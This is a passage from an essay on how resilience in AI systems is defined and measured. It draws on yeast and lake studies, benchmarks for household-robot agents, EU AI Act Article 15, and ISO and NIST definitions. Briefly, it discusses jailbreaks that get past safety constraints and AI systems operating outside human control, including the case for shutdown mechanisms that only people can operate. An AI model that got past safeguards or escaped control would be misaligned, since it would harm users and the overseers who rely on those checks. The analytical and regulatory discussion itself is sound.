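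A laboratory experiment with yeast provides some of the clearest evidence that the two measures can agree. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside their walls, so each cell lives partly on sugar that its neighbours have released, and a population that is too sparse dies out. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, moved a small fraction of each population into fresh sucrose every day, which has the same effect as a death rate. At each of eight levels of dilution, they started populations at many densities to find the critical density below which a population went extinct. With heavier dilution, the density at which populations settled fell and the critical density rose, until these densities met at a dilution of roughly 1 in 1,600.

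The researchers tested tolerance separately with a day of salty water. Populations under light dilution recovered, but those under heavier dilution died. Recovery also slowed near the collapse. The time over which fluctuations stayed correlated, which in theory equals the return time, grew from less than two days to more than a week. The size of the fluctuations relative to average density more than quadrupled, and began to increase at a dilution of around 1 in 1,000, well before the collapse.

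This is strong evidence because Dai and colleagues had located the threshold independently of the warning signs and had at least 46 copies of each population to compare. Someone monitoring a single AI service has one record of its behaviour and usually doesn't know where the threshold is.

Three years later, some of the same researchers found a limit to the method. In *Relation between stability and resilience determines the performance of early warning signals*, Dai, Korolev and Gore (2015) drove yeast to collapse either by increasing the dilution 10 per cent a day or by cutting the sugar 20 per cent a day. Fluctuations grew before both collapses, but in further tests under constant conditions they grew more with dilution than with lack of sugar for the same loss of tolerance. A manager who had learned from dilution what level of fluctuation is dangerous would therefore react too late to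 a decline caused by lack of sugar.

In a model of the yeast, the researchers then cut the density that the food could support by 70 per cent and, at the same time, eased the dilution from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 600. The population lost tolerance but recovered faster, so the warning signs faded as the danger grew. The researchers suggest that the same could happen to a wild species whose habitat keeps breaking up while people hunt it less.

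A small change to the earlier equation shows how this can happen. In d*x*/d*t* = *m* − *cx*², the return rate is 2√(*mc*) and the distance to the threshold is 2√(*m*/*c*). If *m* stays at 1 and *c* rises from 1 to 4, the return rate doubles from 2 to 4 while the distance halves from 2 to 1. A tester using small pushes would record an improvement. An update to an AI system usually changes many things at once, so faster recovery afterward is not good evidence that the system can take a larger disturbance.

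### False alarms and missed ones

Most monitoring relies on fluctuations rather than deliberate pushes, and fluctuations can grow for reasons other than slower recovery. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) points out that a noisier environment makes a system vary more even if it recovers just as fast. A new measuring instrument can have the same effect. Recovery can also slow before a smooth change rather than a sudden collapse. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the warning signs but have no critical transition.

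Missed alarms are at least as serious for safety. A system can cross its threshold without slowing beforehand if it is hit by a single large shock or if conditions change faster than it can follow. This limits the indicators' use for AI systems, since a new jailbreak is more like a sudden shock than a gradual decline. In the simulations in *No warning for slow transitions*, the indicators also failed to show a significant rise in more runs when the system responded more slowly, for records of the same length.

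*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) examined plant and animal plankton in nine lakes with long records. Only 4 of the 18 series showed the pattern expected of a true critical transition. Most of the warning signals did no better than chance, even though the researchers had chosen the data processing most likely to make the signals work in the lakes that changed.

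Engineers have had some success with machines, whose behaviour they can record hundreds of times a second. In *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, and increased the force tipping the pole over. Their indicator was the correlation between successive values of the motor's force, after removing slow trends. It rose from 0.74 at normal force to 0.79 at double and 0.83 at two and a half times. At triple force the pole fell in 98 of 100 runs. The average error in the pole's angle barely changed between normal and double force, so the indicator provided information that ordinary performance did not.

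That indicator would be hard to turn into a pass mark, though. The unaltered system scored 0.74 in one set of simulations and 0.71 in another, where the cart started in a slightly different position. This 0.03 difference is more than half the effect of doubling the force.

Van Beers and colleagues also flew a real four-rotor drone with a trimmed propeller. While the drone hovered, the indicator detected damage that reduced the rotor's thrust by 21.5 per cent, but not damage that reduced it by about 14.5 per cent. It did detect the milder damage on a figure-of-eight course, which the drone could still follow. With the heavier damage, the drone crashed in three of five flights on that course and lost control at times in the other two. A regulator who accepted a hovering test would have passed the drone with the milder damage, even though it was closer to losing control than an undamaged one.

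### Ten household agents

The benchmark in *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (August 2026) is the most direct comparison of the measures for agents that run on language models. It covers ten methods of controlling a simulated robot in 400 household tasks, such as finding objects and carrying them to another room, and reports three measures of resilience. *Recovery cost* is the extra planning, movement and risk of getting back on course, relative to the work remaining. *Instability* is how much the course of a task changes after a small change in the instructions or conditions. *Stress capacity* is the highest stress, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which the agent still performs acceptably. These measures correspond roughly to return speed (in effort instead of time), resistance and tolerance.

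| Method | Recovery cost (lower is better) | Instability (lower is better) | Stress capacity (higher is better) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 6.5 | 0.239 | 0.50 | 38.5 |
| CoPAL | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 | 55.8 |
| AgentEvolver | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 | 48.8 |
| CLARE | 21.6 | 0.344 | 0.72 | 28.4 |
| Baseline | 25.0 | 0.200 | 0.79 | 53.0 |
| SMART-LLM | 28.2 | 0.339 | 0.40 | 55.7 |
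| CycleVLA | 35.5 | 0.400 | 0.72 | 22.2 |
| SayCan | 38.5 | 0.283 | 0.78 | 57.0 |
| InnerMono | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 | 49.5 |
| Reflexion | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 | 56.3 |

A different method leads each of the four columns. Reflexion and CoPAL complete almost the same share of tasks, but Reflexion's recovery cost is 4.8 times CoPAL's. CoPAL comes closest to leading overall, with the best stress capacity and the second-lowest recovery cost, but it ranks seventh on instability and takes more simulated steps than any other method except SMART-LLM.

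A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In the published table, the rank correlation between low recovery cost and high stress capacity is −0.02, so for these methods, recovery cost is almost no help in predicting stress capacity.

This is surprising because the formula for stress capacity includes recovery cost. At each level of stress, the formula compares progress, completion, recovery cost, stability and safety with their required levels. Each comparison gives a ratio, which is at least 1 if the agent meets the requirement. The formula averages the lowest few ratios, and the stress capacity is the highest stress at which this average is still at least 1. A lower recovery cost cannot by itself reduce stress capacity, so the other four quantities must have outweighed it.

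The averaging is a weakness in a safety test. Suppose the formula averages the two lowest ratios, which are 0.6 for safety and 1.5 for progress. The agent passes with an average of 1.05, even though it falls well short of the safety requirement. Using only the lowest ratio would prevent this, and the benchmark applies that stricter rule to individual runs.

Recovery cost, like average recovery time, leaves out runs that never recover. This may partly explain why ReAct has the lowest recovery cost even though it completes only 38.5 per cent of its tasks.

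The measures do move together in one part of the benchmark. As the researchers increased the stress, the agents' safety margin shrank and their recovery cost rose, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between stress and cost. The yeast showed the same pattern as dilution increased. A company monitoring its own product can see several measures worsen together as one condition worsens, but a regulator comparing products that differ in design may find that the same measures give unrelated rankings.

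### Gains on one measure and losses on another

The researchers also modified an agent three times, each time to improve one measure. To improve its performance under high stress, they added a monitor that detected when the agent was stuck and told it to do something useful or stop. Completion under stress rose from 83.3 to 91.7 per cent, but recovery cost rose by 171 per cent, from 36.7 to 99.6. This may be because the agent now carried on with hard tasks that it would otherwise have abandoned, and had to recover from the problems it met there. If so, the higher recovery cost mostly reflected better behaviour.

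Feedback on recent errors cut recovery cost by 43 per cent, but completion under stress fell from 88.7 to 81.9 per cent. The third change, a running record of the plan, was meant to make the agent steadier. It lowered the instability score by only 0.24 per cent, although replanning from one step to the next became about 20 per cent steadier. Recovery cost fell by 16 per cent, but completion under stress fell from 90.3 to 75.0 per cent.

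These figures show that trade-offs occurred, but they are rough. The unmodified agent's recovery cost was 59, 51 and 37 in the three comparisons, so the test conditions or chance had a large effect, and the results have no margins of error. The figures also do not show that the trade-offs are unavoidable. CoPAL performs better than Reflexion on both recovery cost and stress capacity, so a better design can sometimes improve both.

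The benchmark leaves out sustained adaptability, the last of Woods's four concepts, because it is harder to observe within a single run. A method like system C, which starts badly and improves with each disturbance, would therefore score poorly and get no credit for improving.

### What ten methods can show

The benchmark contains several clear cases in which the two measures disagree. ReAct uses far fewer resources to recover than Reflexion does, but Reflexion withstands more stress, and both differences are well outside the published margins of error. The order in which a standard ranked these two would therefore depend on which measure it used.

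Ten methods are far too few to show how closely the measures are related in general. The correlation across them is −0.02, but if they were a random sample, the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.6. Narrowing that margin to about 0.2 either way would take nearly 100 methods. The result also depends heavily on individual methods. Removing ReAct and AgentEvolver raises the correlation to 0.56, and removing only CoPAL lowers it to −0.29.

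Some of the disagreement may also come from the choice of tasks, since the same measure can rank models differently on different tasks. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading language models 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, one based on professional work such as banking and law, the other on using software tools. They then made the instructions, background information or tool descriptions incomplete, cluttered or wrong, and measured the share of its score that each model lost. The rank correlation between the losses on the two benchmarks is only 0.05. Kimi-K3 had the smallest loss on the professional tasks but the sixth smallest on the software tasks.

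Chance probably also contributed to that result. Qwen3.8-Max completed only 3 of the 25 software tasks without disturbance, so one more success would have changed its percentage loss considerably. Still, if two sets of tasks can produce unrelated rankings on resistance alone, a low correlation between recovery cost and stress capacity does not by itself prove that they measure different things. Repeating each measure on a second set of tasks would show how consistent its rankings are, and that consistency limits how strongly it can correlate with any other measure.

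Success rates can also miss extra resource use outside tests with simulated robots. Xu and colleagues found a pattern like Reflexion's in one of their models, Hunyuan-3-High, whose successful runs used 73 per cent more tokens on average when the researchers had altered the inputs. The median hardly changed, because a few very long runs accounted for the increase.

The household results may not carry over to physical robots, and *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* leaves that question to future work. For instance, a simulated robot can drop a glass without breaking it. To check whether the underlying language model mattered, the researchers tried three models, all with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The stronger models completed more tasks, but all three had similar resilience profiles. Much larger models might have different profiles.

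Anyone who wants to use return speed in place of tolerance would need to find the AI system's threshold directly under several conditions, time the recovery under each, and check that the threshold and recovery time change together, as Dai and colleagues did for yeast. For the grid assistant, the tester could do this in simulation by adding false readings until the assistant fails, first with all its meters working and then with two, four and six dead. If recovery from a small error slowed steadily as the number of tolerable false readings fell, operators could use recovery time to monitor the effect of dead meters. They would have to repeat the check after retraining the assistant.

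## What laws and standards ask for

When two measures of resilience rank the same products differently, the result of a conformity assessment can depend on which measure the assessor thinks the law means. The central legal text is Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for *high-risk* AI systems. These are mostly safety-related parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, or systems for sensitive areas such as hiring, policing and electricity supply.

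The grid assistant would probably count as high-risk. The Act covers AI that serves as a safety component in electricity supply, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the definition of such a component. It now includes any component that is meant to reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. Because the assistant's bad advice could black out a city, it could meet the second condition even if its maker sold it only to make the grid more efficient.

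Article 15 uses the word "resilient" twice without defining it, and several of its other phrases imply further properties:

| Phrase | Threat | Property it seems to assume |
|---|---|---|
| "perform consistently" (paragraph 1) | Any | Little variation from nominal behaviour |
| "as resilient as possible" (paragraph 4) | Errors, faults and inconsistencies | Resistance or tolerance |
| "backup or fail-safe plans" (paragraph 4) | The same | Continued service, or a safe stop |
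| Duties on "feedback loops" (paragraph 4) | The system's own outputs | Limits on adaptation |
| "resilient against attempts" to alter the system (paragraph 5) | Unauthorised third parties | Tolerance |
| "detect, respond to, resolve" (paragraph 5) | Attacks on data, models or inputs | Return, with no deadline |

### Errors and faults

Paragraph 4 of Article 15 describes a system that keeps working when something goes wrong in it or around it. That is resistance if the fault is of ordinary size, and tolerance if testers keep increasing the fault. This description mentions neither recovery nor time, but Article 15 doesn't rule out the other common sense of resilience. A provider whose assistant fails badly and recovers within seconds could therefore still argue that the assistant is resilient.

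The wording "as possible" favors more resilience but sets no required level. It also treats resilience as a single quantity that a provider can keep increasing. In the tests on simulated household robots, feedback on recent errors reduced the effort needed to recover but lowered task completion under stress. Deciding which version was as resilient as possible therefore requires choosing a measure first. Paragraph 1 requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness, so an assessor would probably read the two provisions together and expect whatever is feasible in proportion to the risk, but would still have to decide what to test.

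Consistency raises a similar difficulty. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that the Act defines neither "consistent" performance nor the "lifecycle" over which a system must achieve it. If consistency means little variation, a steady record would satisfy the rule, but it can hide falling tolerance, as it did with the Lake Michigan trout. A strict reading would also count against an assistant that improved after retraining. A better requirement would be that performance never falls below the level the provider has declared. Article 13 requires providers to state in the instructions the level of robustness they have tested, so a declared level should exist, although the provider chooses how to express it.

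Paragraph 4 treats adaptation as a source of error in systems that keep learning after they are sold. The provider must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose the grid assistant retrains on its own records and wrongly keeps cutting power to one district. The records show low consumption there, so the next version learns to send the district even less. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't require learning to make the next disturbance less harmful.

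### Attacks

Paragraph 5 covers deliberate attempts to change how a system behaves. Nolte and colleagues conclude that both paragraphs require resilience against anything that disrupts consistent performance, and differ only in whether the cause is accidental (paragraph 4) or intentional (paragraph 5). Paragraph 4 applies if three of the grid assistant's meters break, and paragraph 5 applies if an intruder alters the same three readings, even if the assistant receives the same numbers and gives the same advice in both cases. The required level of resilience may also differ, because paragraph 5 requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

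Nolte and colleagues call this division artificial. An earlier EU law, the Cybersecurity Act, includes accidental causes in its definition of cybersecurity, and a certificate under that law can serve as proof that a system meets the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. An assessor might therefore apply the wider definition or the narrower one. The AI Act's history adds to the confusion, because the 2019 ethics guidelines it builds on placed attacks under technical robustness, and one of its recitals (explanatory passages that are not strictly binding) still does.

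Despite this criticism, the division is useful for measurement because basin stability suits accidents and worst-case distance suits attacks. A grid assistant with one weak pair of meters could do well under paragraph 4 and badly under paragraph 5. The same set of false readings can be used for both tests if the tester also searches for the weakest combination.

Paragraph 5 also lists measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks such as planting false examples in training data. Prevention makes a successful attack less likely, while detection and repair determine how soon the service recovers. The paragraph sets no deadline for detection or repair. A provider that repairs a filter in three weeks has resolved the attack, as has one that repairs it in three hours, but if harm builds up steadily, the slower repair allows 168 times as much harm.

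Jailbreaks fit the paragraph awkwardly because it concerns "unauthorised third parties", and a customer who jailbreaks a chat service has permission to use it. Nolte and colleagues still place jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity because they exploit vulnerabilities to get past safety constraints. Their reading seems better, since permission to use a service hardly includes permission to disable its safeguards. No court has ruled on this because Article 15 doesn't apply yet.

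These duties apply to whole systems, whereas machine-learning research often focuses on models. An output filter or a well-trained dispatcher could make up for a weak model, so a benchmark result for the model alone is not enough to show whether a system complies.

### Duties after the sale

Other parts of the AI Act require providers to do most of the work of adaptation. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime. The Commission can no longer impose a common template for the monitoring plan and must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers can now design plans that suit their own organisations, but regulators may find the results harder to compare if, for example, one provider records recovery times and another records only outages.

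Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action. If a system no longer complies, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. These rules make learning from failure a legal duty, but they don't require evidence that the next disturbance did less harm. A provider could investigate every incident thoroughly and still have a system that kept failing in the same way.

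A large improvement may itself need approval, because Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes to a system that keeps learning are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. This exception suits foreseeable disturbances. The grid assistant's provider could document how the assistant will adjust to ageing meters, but not how it will respond to an attack that nobody has imagined. A new assessment need not delay the grid assistant for long, because its provider carries out the assessment itself. The delay would matter more for products that need an outside assessor.

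The 2026 amendment also gives providers a reason to leave old systems unchanged. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk model before the new rules start to apply can keep selling identical units without meeting those rules, but loses this exemption if it significantly changes the design. A grid assistant first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale with a known weakness, while an improved version would have to meet Article 15 in full. The strength of this incentive depends on whether retraining on records of past faults would count as a design change, which is unclear.

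### General-purpose models

Many of the language models in the jailbreak tests are *general-purpose* models, which can perform many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products. Article 15 doesn't apply to such a model by itself. Nolte and colleagues compare Article 15 with Article 55, which covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and track and report serious incidents. Providers must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

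Article 55 contains no general duty of robustness. If a model's manner changes during a long conversation, or its safeguards disappear after a little further training, the provider would have to deal with the problem only if it contributed to a systemic risk. Codes of practice can fill in some of the detail, and providers may rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate. But according to the European Union, these codes have limited legal effect and don't give a presumption of conformity.

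The duty of resilience instead falls on the company that builds a high-risk system around the model. If the grid assistant uses another company's language model, the assistant's provider has to meet Article 15 for a component it may be unable to inspect or retrain. The provider can add filters, check the advice against a simulation of the grid, and repeat its tests whenever the supplier changes the model. In its 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, expects the standards for high-risk systems to cover such combinations of system and model. The Commission's request for standards excludes the duties of the model's developer.

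### The timetable and the missing standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, which would include the grid assistant, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its main reasons were that the standards were late and that member states had not set up the authorities they needed in time.

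Two further changes affect where providers find their resilience requirements. AI in machinery, such as factory robots, moves to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and the Commission must write corresponding requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment also repeats a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, in the AI Act. Under this rule, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential cybersecurity requirements counts as meeting those in Article 15, as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers them. This gives providers a second way to comply with paragraph 5 but not with paragraph 4.

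The draft European standard for paragraph 5 is prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*, from CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies that write most European standards. National standards bodies received it for comment on 7 May 2026, a year after the Commission's original deadline of 30 April 2025. The catalogue lists a publication date of 12 January 2027. Even after publication, following the standard would give no presumption of conformity until the Official Journal published its reference.

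The draft takes its structure from paragraph 5. It covers poisoned training data, poisoned models, deceptive inputs, attacks on confidentiality and model flaws, and sets out how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each one. A separate chapter on testing has a clause on acceptance criteria and includes assumptions about what the attacker knows, without which a tolerance figure means little. No heading in that chapter mentions recovery, so testers may mostly check whether attacks succeed. A provider may replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable if it justifies the alternative in its documentation. CEN-CENELEC warns that the measures don't guarantee protection against every possible attack.

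The same committee is preparing prEN 18229-2, a standard on accuracy and robustness. The harmonised standard of October 2026 covers only quality management, so neither robustness nor cybersecurity had a harmonised standard by then.

JRC says a robustness standard should set criteria for choosing protective measures and specify the conditions under which providers should measure, monitor and report robustness. But it warns that a standard may be unable to prescribe how to measure robustness for every system. If the final text follows this advice, each provider will choose its own metric and justify the choice. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos designed their recovery metrics to help meet this need, and the Resilience Gap could be used as a metric for jailbreaks, but no harmonised standard has adopted either.

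Some flexibility is unavoidable, because a loan-scoring system and a surgical robot can't share a pass mark. A standard could still require every provider to name the disturbance, the variable, the period and the property it measures. This would stop a provider from reporting a fast recovery as if it were high tolerance, though the results of different products would still not be comparable.

### ISO's definitions

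ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the European edition of ISO/IEC 22989, sets out the international vocabulary for AI. It defines *resilience* as a system's ability to recover operational condition quickly after an incident, so resilience here means return speed. It defines *robustness* as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. This definition combines resistance and tolerance and sets no upper limit on the disturbance, so no finite test could show that a system is robust.

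Article 15(4) uses the word "resilient", so an assessor who interpreted it with this vocabulary would measure how long a system takes to recover. An assessor who noticed that the paragraph is about robustness would instead measure how far performance falls. The JRC takes an intermediate position, describing robustness as resilience to errors and faults during use. The European edition of the vocabulary reproduces the international text unchanged, but it is not a harmonised standard, so its definitions don't determine what the Act means.

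A related standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), explains how to use mathematical proof to assess a neural network's robustness. It distinguishes four kinds of property. *Stability* is whether the output stays the same over a given range of inputs. It resembles tolerance, and an image classifier's certified radius is one example. *Sensitivity* is how much the output varies when the inputs change, the reverse of resistance. *Relevance* is how much each input contributes to the output. *Reachability* is whether a network that controls something over many steps can arrive at a given set of states, such as a blackout. None of the four is a recovery time, so a network could satisfy the whole standard without there being any evidence that it is resilient as ISO/IEC 22989 defines the term.

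In June 2026 a different ISO/IEC committee published ISO/IEC 9837, a standard with a much broader account of resilience. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026) applies to engineered systems in general and describes resilience as the ability to avoid, withstand and recover from adversity. Its draft, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2024), defined resilience as the "ability to provide required capability" when faced with adversity, with a note that this includes anticipating and adapting to a disruptive event, resisting it, or quickly recovering from it.

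According to the draft's short history, engineers first used "resilience" to mean recovery, then added the ability to withstand stress, and most recently added avoidance. They kept all three meanings, whereas ecologists argued over which to keep. The combined definition works as a checklist for designers but is too broad for a pass mark. Avoidance doesn't describe how a system responds to a disturbance. If a grid operator moved the meters to a private network, the risk of false readings would fall and resilience in this sense would improve, but the assistant would be just as fragile.

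The draft also allows a system to regain less capability than it lost, so a laboratory using the definition has to set its own level of capability that the system must deliver. The draft gives good advice on how to do this, which is for engineers to identify which capabilities matter, how to measure them, what level is required, and which adversities could affect it over what timescales. This advice puts the ecologists' question of "resilience of what, to what" in engineering terms, although the draft excludes naturally occurring systems from its scope.

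### NIST's definitions

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the best-known guide, the voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (January 2023). Its section on security and resilience, in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), uses two notions of resilience in consecutive paragraphs.

The first paragraph calls an AI system resilient if it can withstand unexpected events, or if it can maintain its "functions and structure" under change and degrade gracefully when necessary. This is close to Holling's idea of persistence, and Walker and colleagues also use "function" and "structure" to define ecological resilience. The second paragraph defines resilience as the ability to return to "normal function" after an unexpected adverse event. This is closer to Pimm's definition, though it doesn't specify how quickly the system must recover.

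The two paragraphs can lead to opposite judgments of the same system. One grid assistant might respond to false readings by offering only simple, cautious advice until an engineer resets it the next day. It degrades gracefully but doesn't return to normal function unaided. Another might give dangerous advice for ten minutes and then return to normal by itself. It recovers, but only after failing in a way that the first paragraph should exclude.

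NIST's companion Playbook suggests how to test the property. Its list of metrics, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.7*, includes downtime and response times, which relate to return speed, and "time-to-bypass", which measures tolerance much like the expert hours that the UK AI Security Institute records. The Playbook also recommends countermeasures that widen the range of conditions from which a system can return to normal function. That goal reconciles the framework's two paragraphs fairly well, because the range is the system's tolerance and it ends where the system can no longer return. A tester could report how wide the range is and how long recovery takes within it. The framework sets no pass marks and leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement.

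NIST's general security guidance is more complete. Its guide to cyber-resilient systems, SP 800-160 Volume 2, sets four goals: anticipate, withstand, recover and adapt. The AI framework's definition covers only withstanding and recovering. Anticipation and adaptation appear only in the framework's advice to organisations, for example to modify their procedures after tests and real incidents. NIST's general guidance has no single definition of resilience either. Its online glossary lists ten, though some are nearly identical. The one from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, is among the most useful for a tester. It requires a system to keep its essential capabilities under stress, even in a degraded state, and to recover "in a time frame consistent with mission needs". An engineer could turn that into a minimum level of capability and a deadline for recovery.

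These texts also differ on which term is broadest. In the AI Act, resilience is part of what makes a system robust and secure. In the draft of ISO/IEC 9837, robustness is one of many means to resilience. NIST treats resilience as part of security and says only that it is related to robustness. The examiner framework from OCC (2026), the US supervisor of national banks, lists operational resilience separately from cybersecurity and testing. A company that sells in several markets could therefore have to file the same test under different headings.

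NIST is now revising the framework. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House has told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these instructions concerns resilience, so the two notions may well survive the revision. A planned profile on AI in critical infrastructure, for which NIST published a concept note in April 2026, is a better opportunity to separate them. NIST could use it to specify how long a power grid's operators can manage without an AI system and how far the system's advice may degrade.

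Other recent work leans towards adaptation. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, in support of a security model that relies on continuous monitoring and updates. In November it published *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 400 participants. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the agency's new term for AI.) The planned work includes updating its incident response guidelines and helping model developers prepare for incidents, so the organisation does the adapting, as in Europe.

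NIST is also still defining terms for attacks on AI agents, and its draft (NIST, 2026) is open for comment until 18 December 2026. NIST's *AI Research*, a page the agency updated in August, says that existing frameworks can't comprehensively address several kinds of attack on machine learning.

### Whether a safe stop counts

Paragraph 4 of Article 15 allows providers to achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". The two kinds of plan work differently. A backup keeps the service running, while a fail-safe plan stops it. Recital 75 of the Act explains fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it meets certain anomalies or leaves set boundaries. A grid assistant that stopped giving advice whenever its readings contradicted one another could therefore count as robust, although its performance would fall to zero.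 The other texts lead to different answers:

| Text | Does a safe stop count as resilience? |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(4) | Yes, as one way to achieve robustness |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Not until the system is working again |
| Draft of ISO/IEC 9837 | Yes, if a safe state is what the system must provide under adversity |
| NIST AI framework, first paragraph | Yes, if the stop is gradual and necessary |
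| NIST AI framework, second paragraph | Not until normal function returns |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Only if something else keeps the essential functions going |

The draft of ISO/IEC 9837 has the most helpful approach because it allows the capability required under adversity to differ from what a system normally provides. When a chat model is asked for a nerve agent, refusal may be enough. The grid assistant can stop if dispatchers can take over in time. Stopping would be dangerous for a system that flies an aircraft, because something has to keep control until landing. The draft also describes "fail soft", a gradual shutdown in order of priority, which may be safer than an abrupt stop when people need time to take over.

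A safe stop can also become a weakness. If three contradictory readings are enough to stop the grid assistant, an intruder who can falsify three readings can switch it off at will. A measure the provider adopted under paragraph 4 to handle faults would then let an attacker alter the system's use, which paragraph 5 is meant to prevent. False alarms are another problem. An assistant that stopped for an hour 40 times in a 30-day month would be unavailable 5.6 per cent of the time, and dispatchers might respond by disabling the stop mechanism.

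An assessor could accept a stop only if the provider shows in a drill that the dispatchers can take over before the grid is in danger, and if the time the assistant spends stopped stays below a fixed limit, even when testers try to trigger a stop.

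## Arguments for each choice

The legal texts allow several readings of "resilient", so whoever sets a pass mark must choose what to measure and defend that choice. The main options are to measure return speed, tolerance or adaptive capacity, or to replace the word with a list of separate quantities. Stating the argument for each option as premises makes it easier to see where a critic must disagree.

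### The case for return speed

1. Every system fails at some point.
2. A tester can time its recovery.
3. A second auditor can repeat the test and get about the same result.

A standard should therefore set a deadline for recovery.

The first premise is true, but a standard based on it alone would give developers little reason to prevent failures. The standard can address this by also limiting how often the system may fail, which adds little work because the tester already records each failure.

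Timing a recovery is harder than the second premise suggests, because a system can recover and then fail again. At about 9.48 am on Friday 31 January 2025, a software fault began to disrupt payments at Barclays. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, Barclays (2025) reported that its app and online banking were back by 1.30 am on Saturday, but that customers had trouble again from 8 am until about midday. The outage lasted about 16 hours or about 26, depending on which recovery counts. If a recovery counted only once service had stayed normal for 12 hours, the figure would be 26.

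A test can also be perfectly repeatable but measure something unimportant, such as how soon a chatbot refuses again after giving a dangerous answer. Supporters of return speed can answer this well only by limiting their claim to harm that people can undo. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) similarly argues that a good recovery from AI systems operating outside anyone's control depends not only on speed but also on leaving people with a working government and a real choice about their future.

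### The case for tolerance

1. Nobody can undo some failures.
2. These failures happen when a disturbance pushes the system past a threshold.
3. A tester can find out how large that disturbance has to be.

A standard should therefore require a system to withstand disturbances up to a stated size.

Engineers can sometimes make failures reversible that would otherwise be permanent. Gruetzemacher separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be impossible, and argues that security engineering can move some from the second group to the first. For example, energy infrastructure could have a fast physical shutdown mechanism that only people can operate. A critic could conclude that money spent on raising tolerance would be better spent on making failures reversible. This is often right for deleted files, which a backup can restore, but a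 backup doesn't help once someone has read instructions for a weapon. Tolerance also still matters wherever the engineering work is unfinished.

The second premise faces a long-standing objection from ecologists, who doubt the usefulness of thresholds. According to Montoya (2018), recent reviews found that tipping points are rare in natural systems, and policies built around them have done damage. In European forests, these policies encouraged thinning and the planting of "resilient" tree species, which harmed biodiversity. The objection is weaker for AI because a tester doesn't have to discover a second stable state. The tester can define the threshold as an irreversible event, such as the loss of the only copy of a database.

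The weakness of the third premise is that a failed attempt to break a system gives only a lower limit on its tolerance. A standard can partly address this by fixing the search in advance, for example by requiring that three specialists each fail to break the system in 40 hours. The result would depend on the specialists, so two laboratories would agree less closely on it than on a recovery time. For irreversible harm, though, a rough measure of tolerance is more useful than a precise measure of recovery time.

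### The case for adaptive capacity

1. The disturbances that will matter most are not yet known.
2. Good results against known disturbances say little about unknown ones.
3. A tester can measure how well a system and its operators would adapt.

A standard should therefore measure adaptation.

Someone can accept that the next disturbance is unknown and still prepare for its effects. A company that loses its AI supplier has the same immediate problem whether the cause was a flood, a cyberattack or a bankruptcy. This objection is strong where the harmful effects are few and easy to list, as on a power grid, but weaker for an agent with broad access to a company's computers, because nobody can list everything it might damage.

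The second premise is right about single tests. *Do we practice what we preach?* gives the example of a flood in which the dikes hold. The pumps behind them never run, so the flood provides no evidence about the pumps, although they are a large part of the area's protection. The paper recommends looking at how a system responds to many different disturbances. This also answers the premise, because varied tests give some evidence about surprises even if one test gives almost none. The paper adds that a disturbance can damage the capacity itself, for instance by destroying backup equipment. A good result from before an incident may therefore not hold after it.

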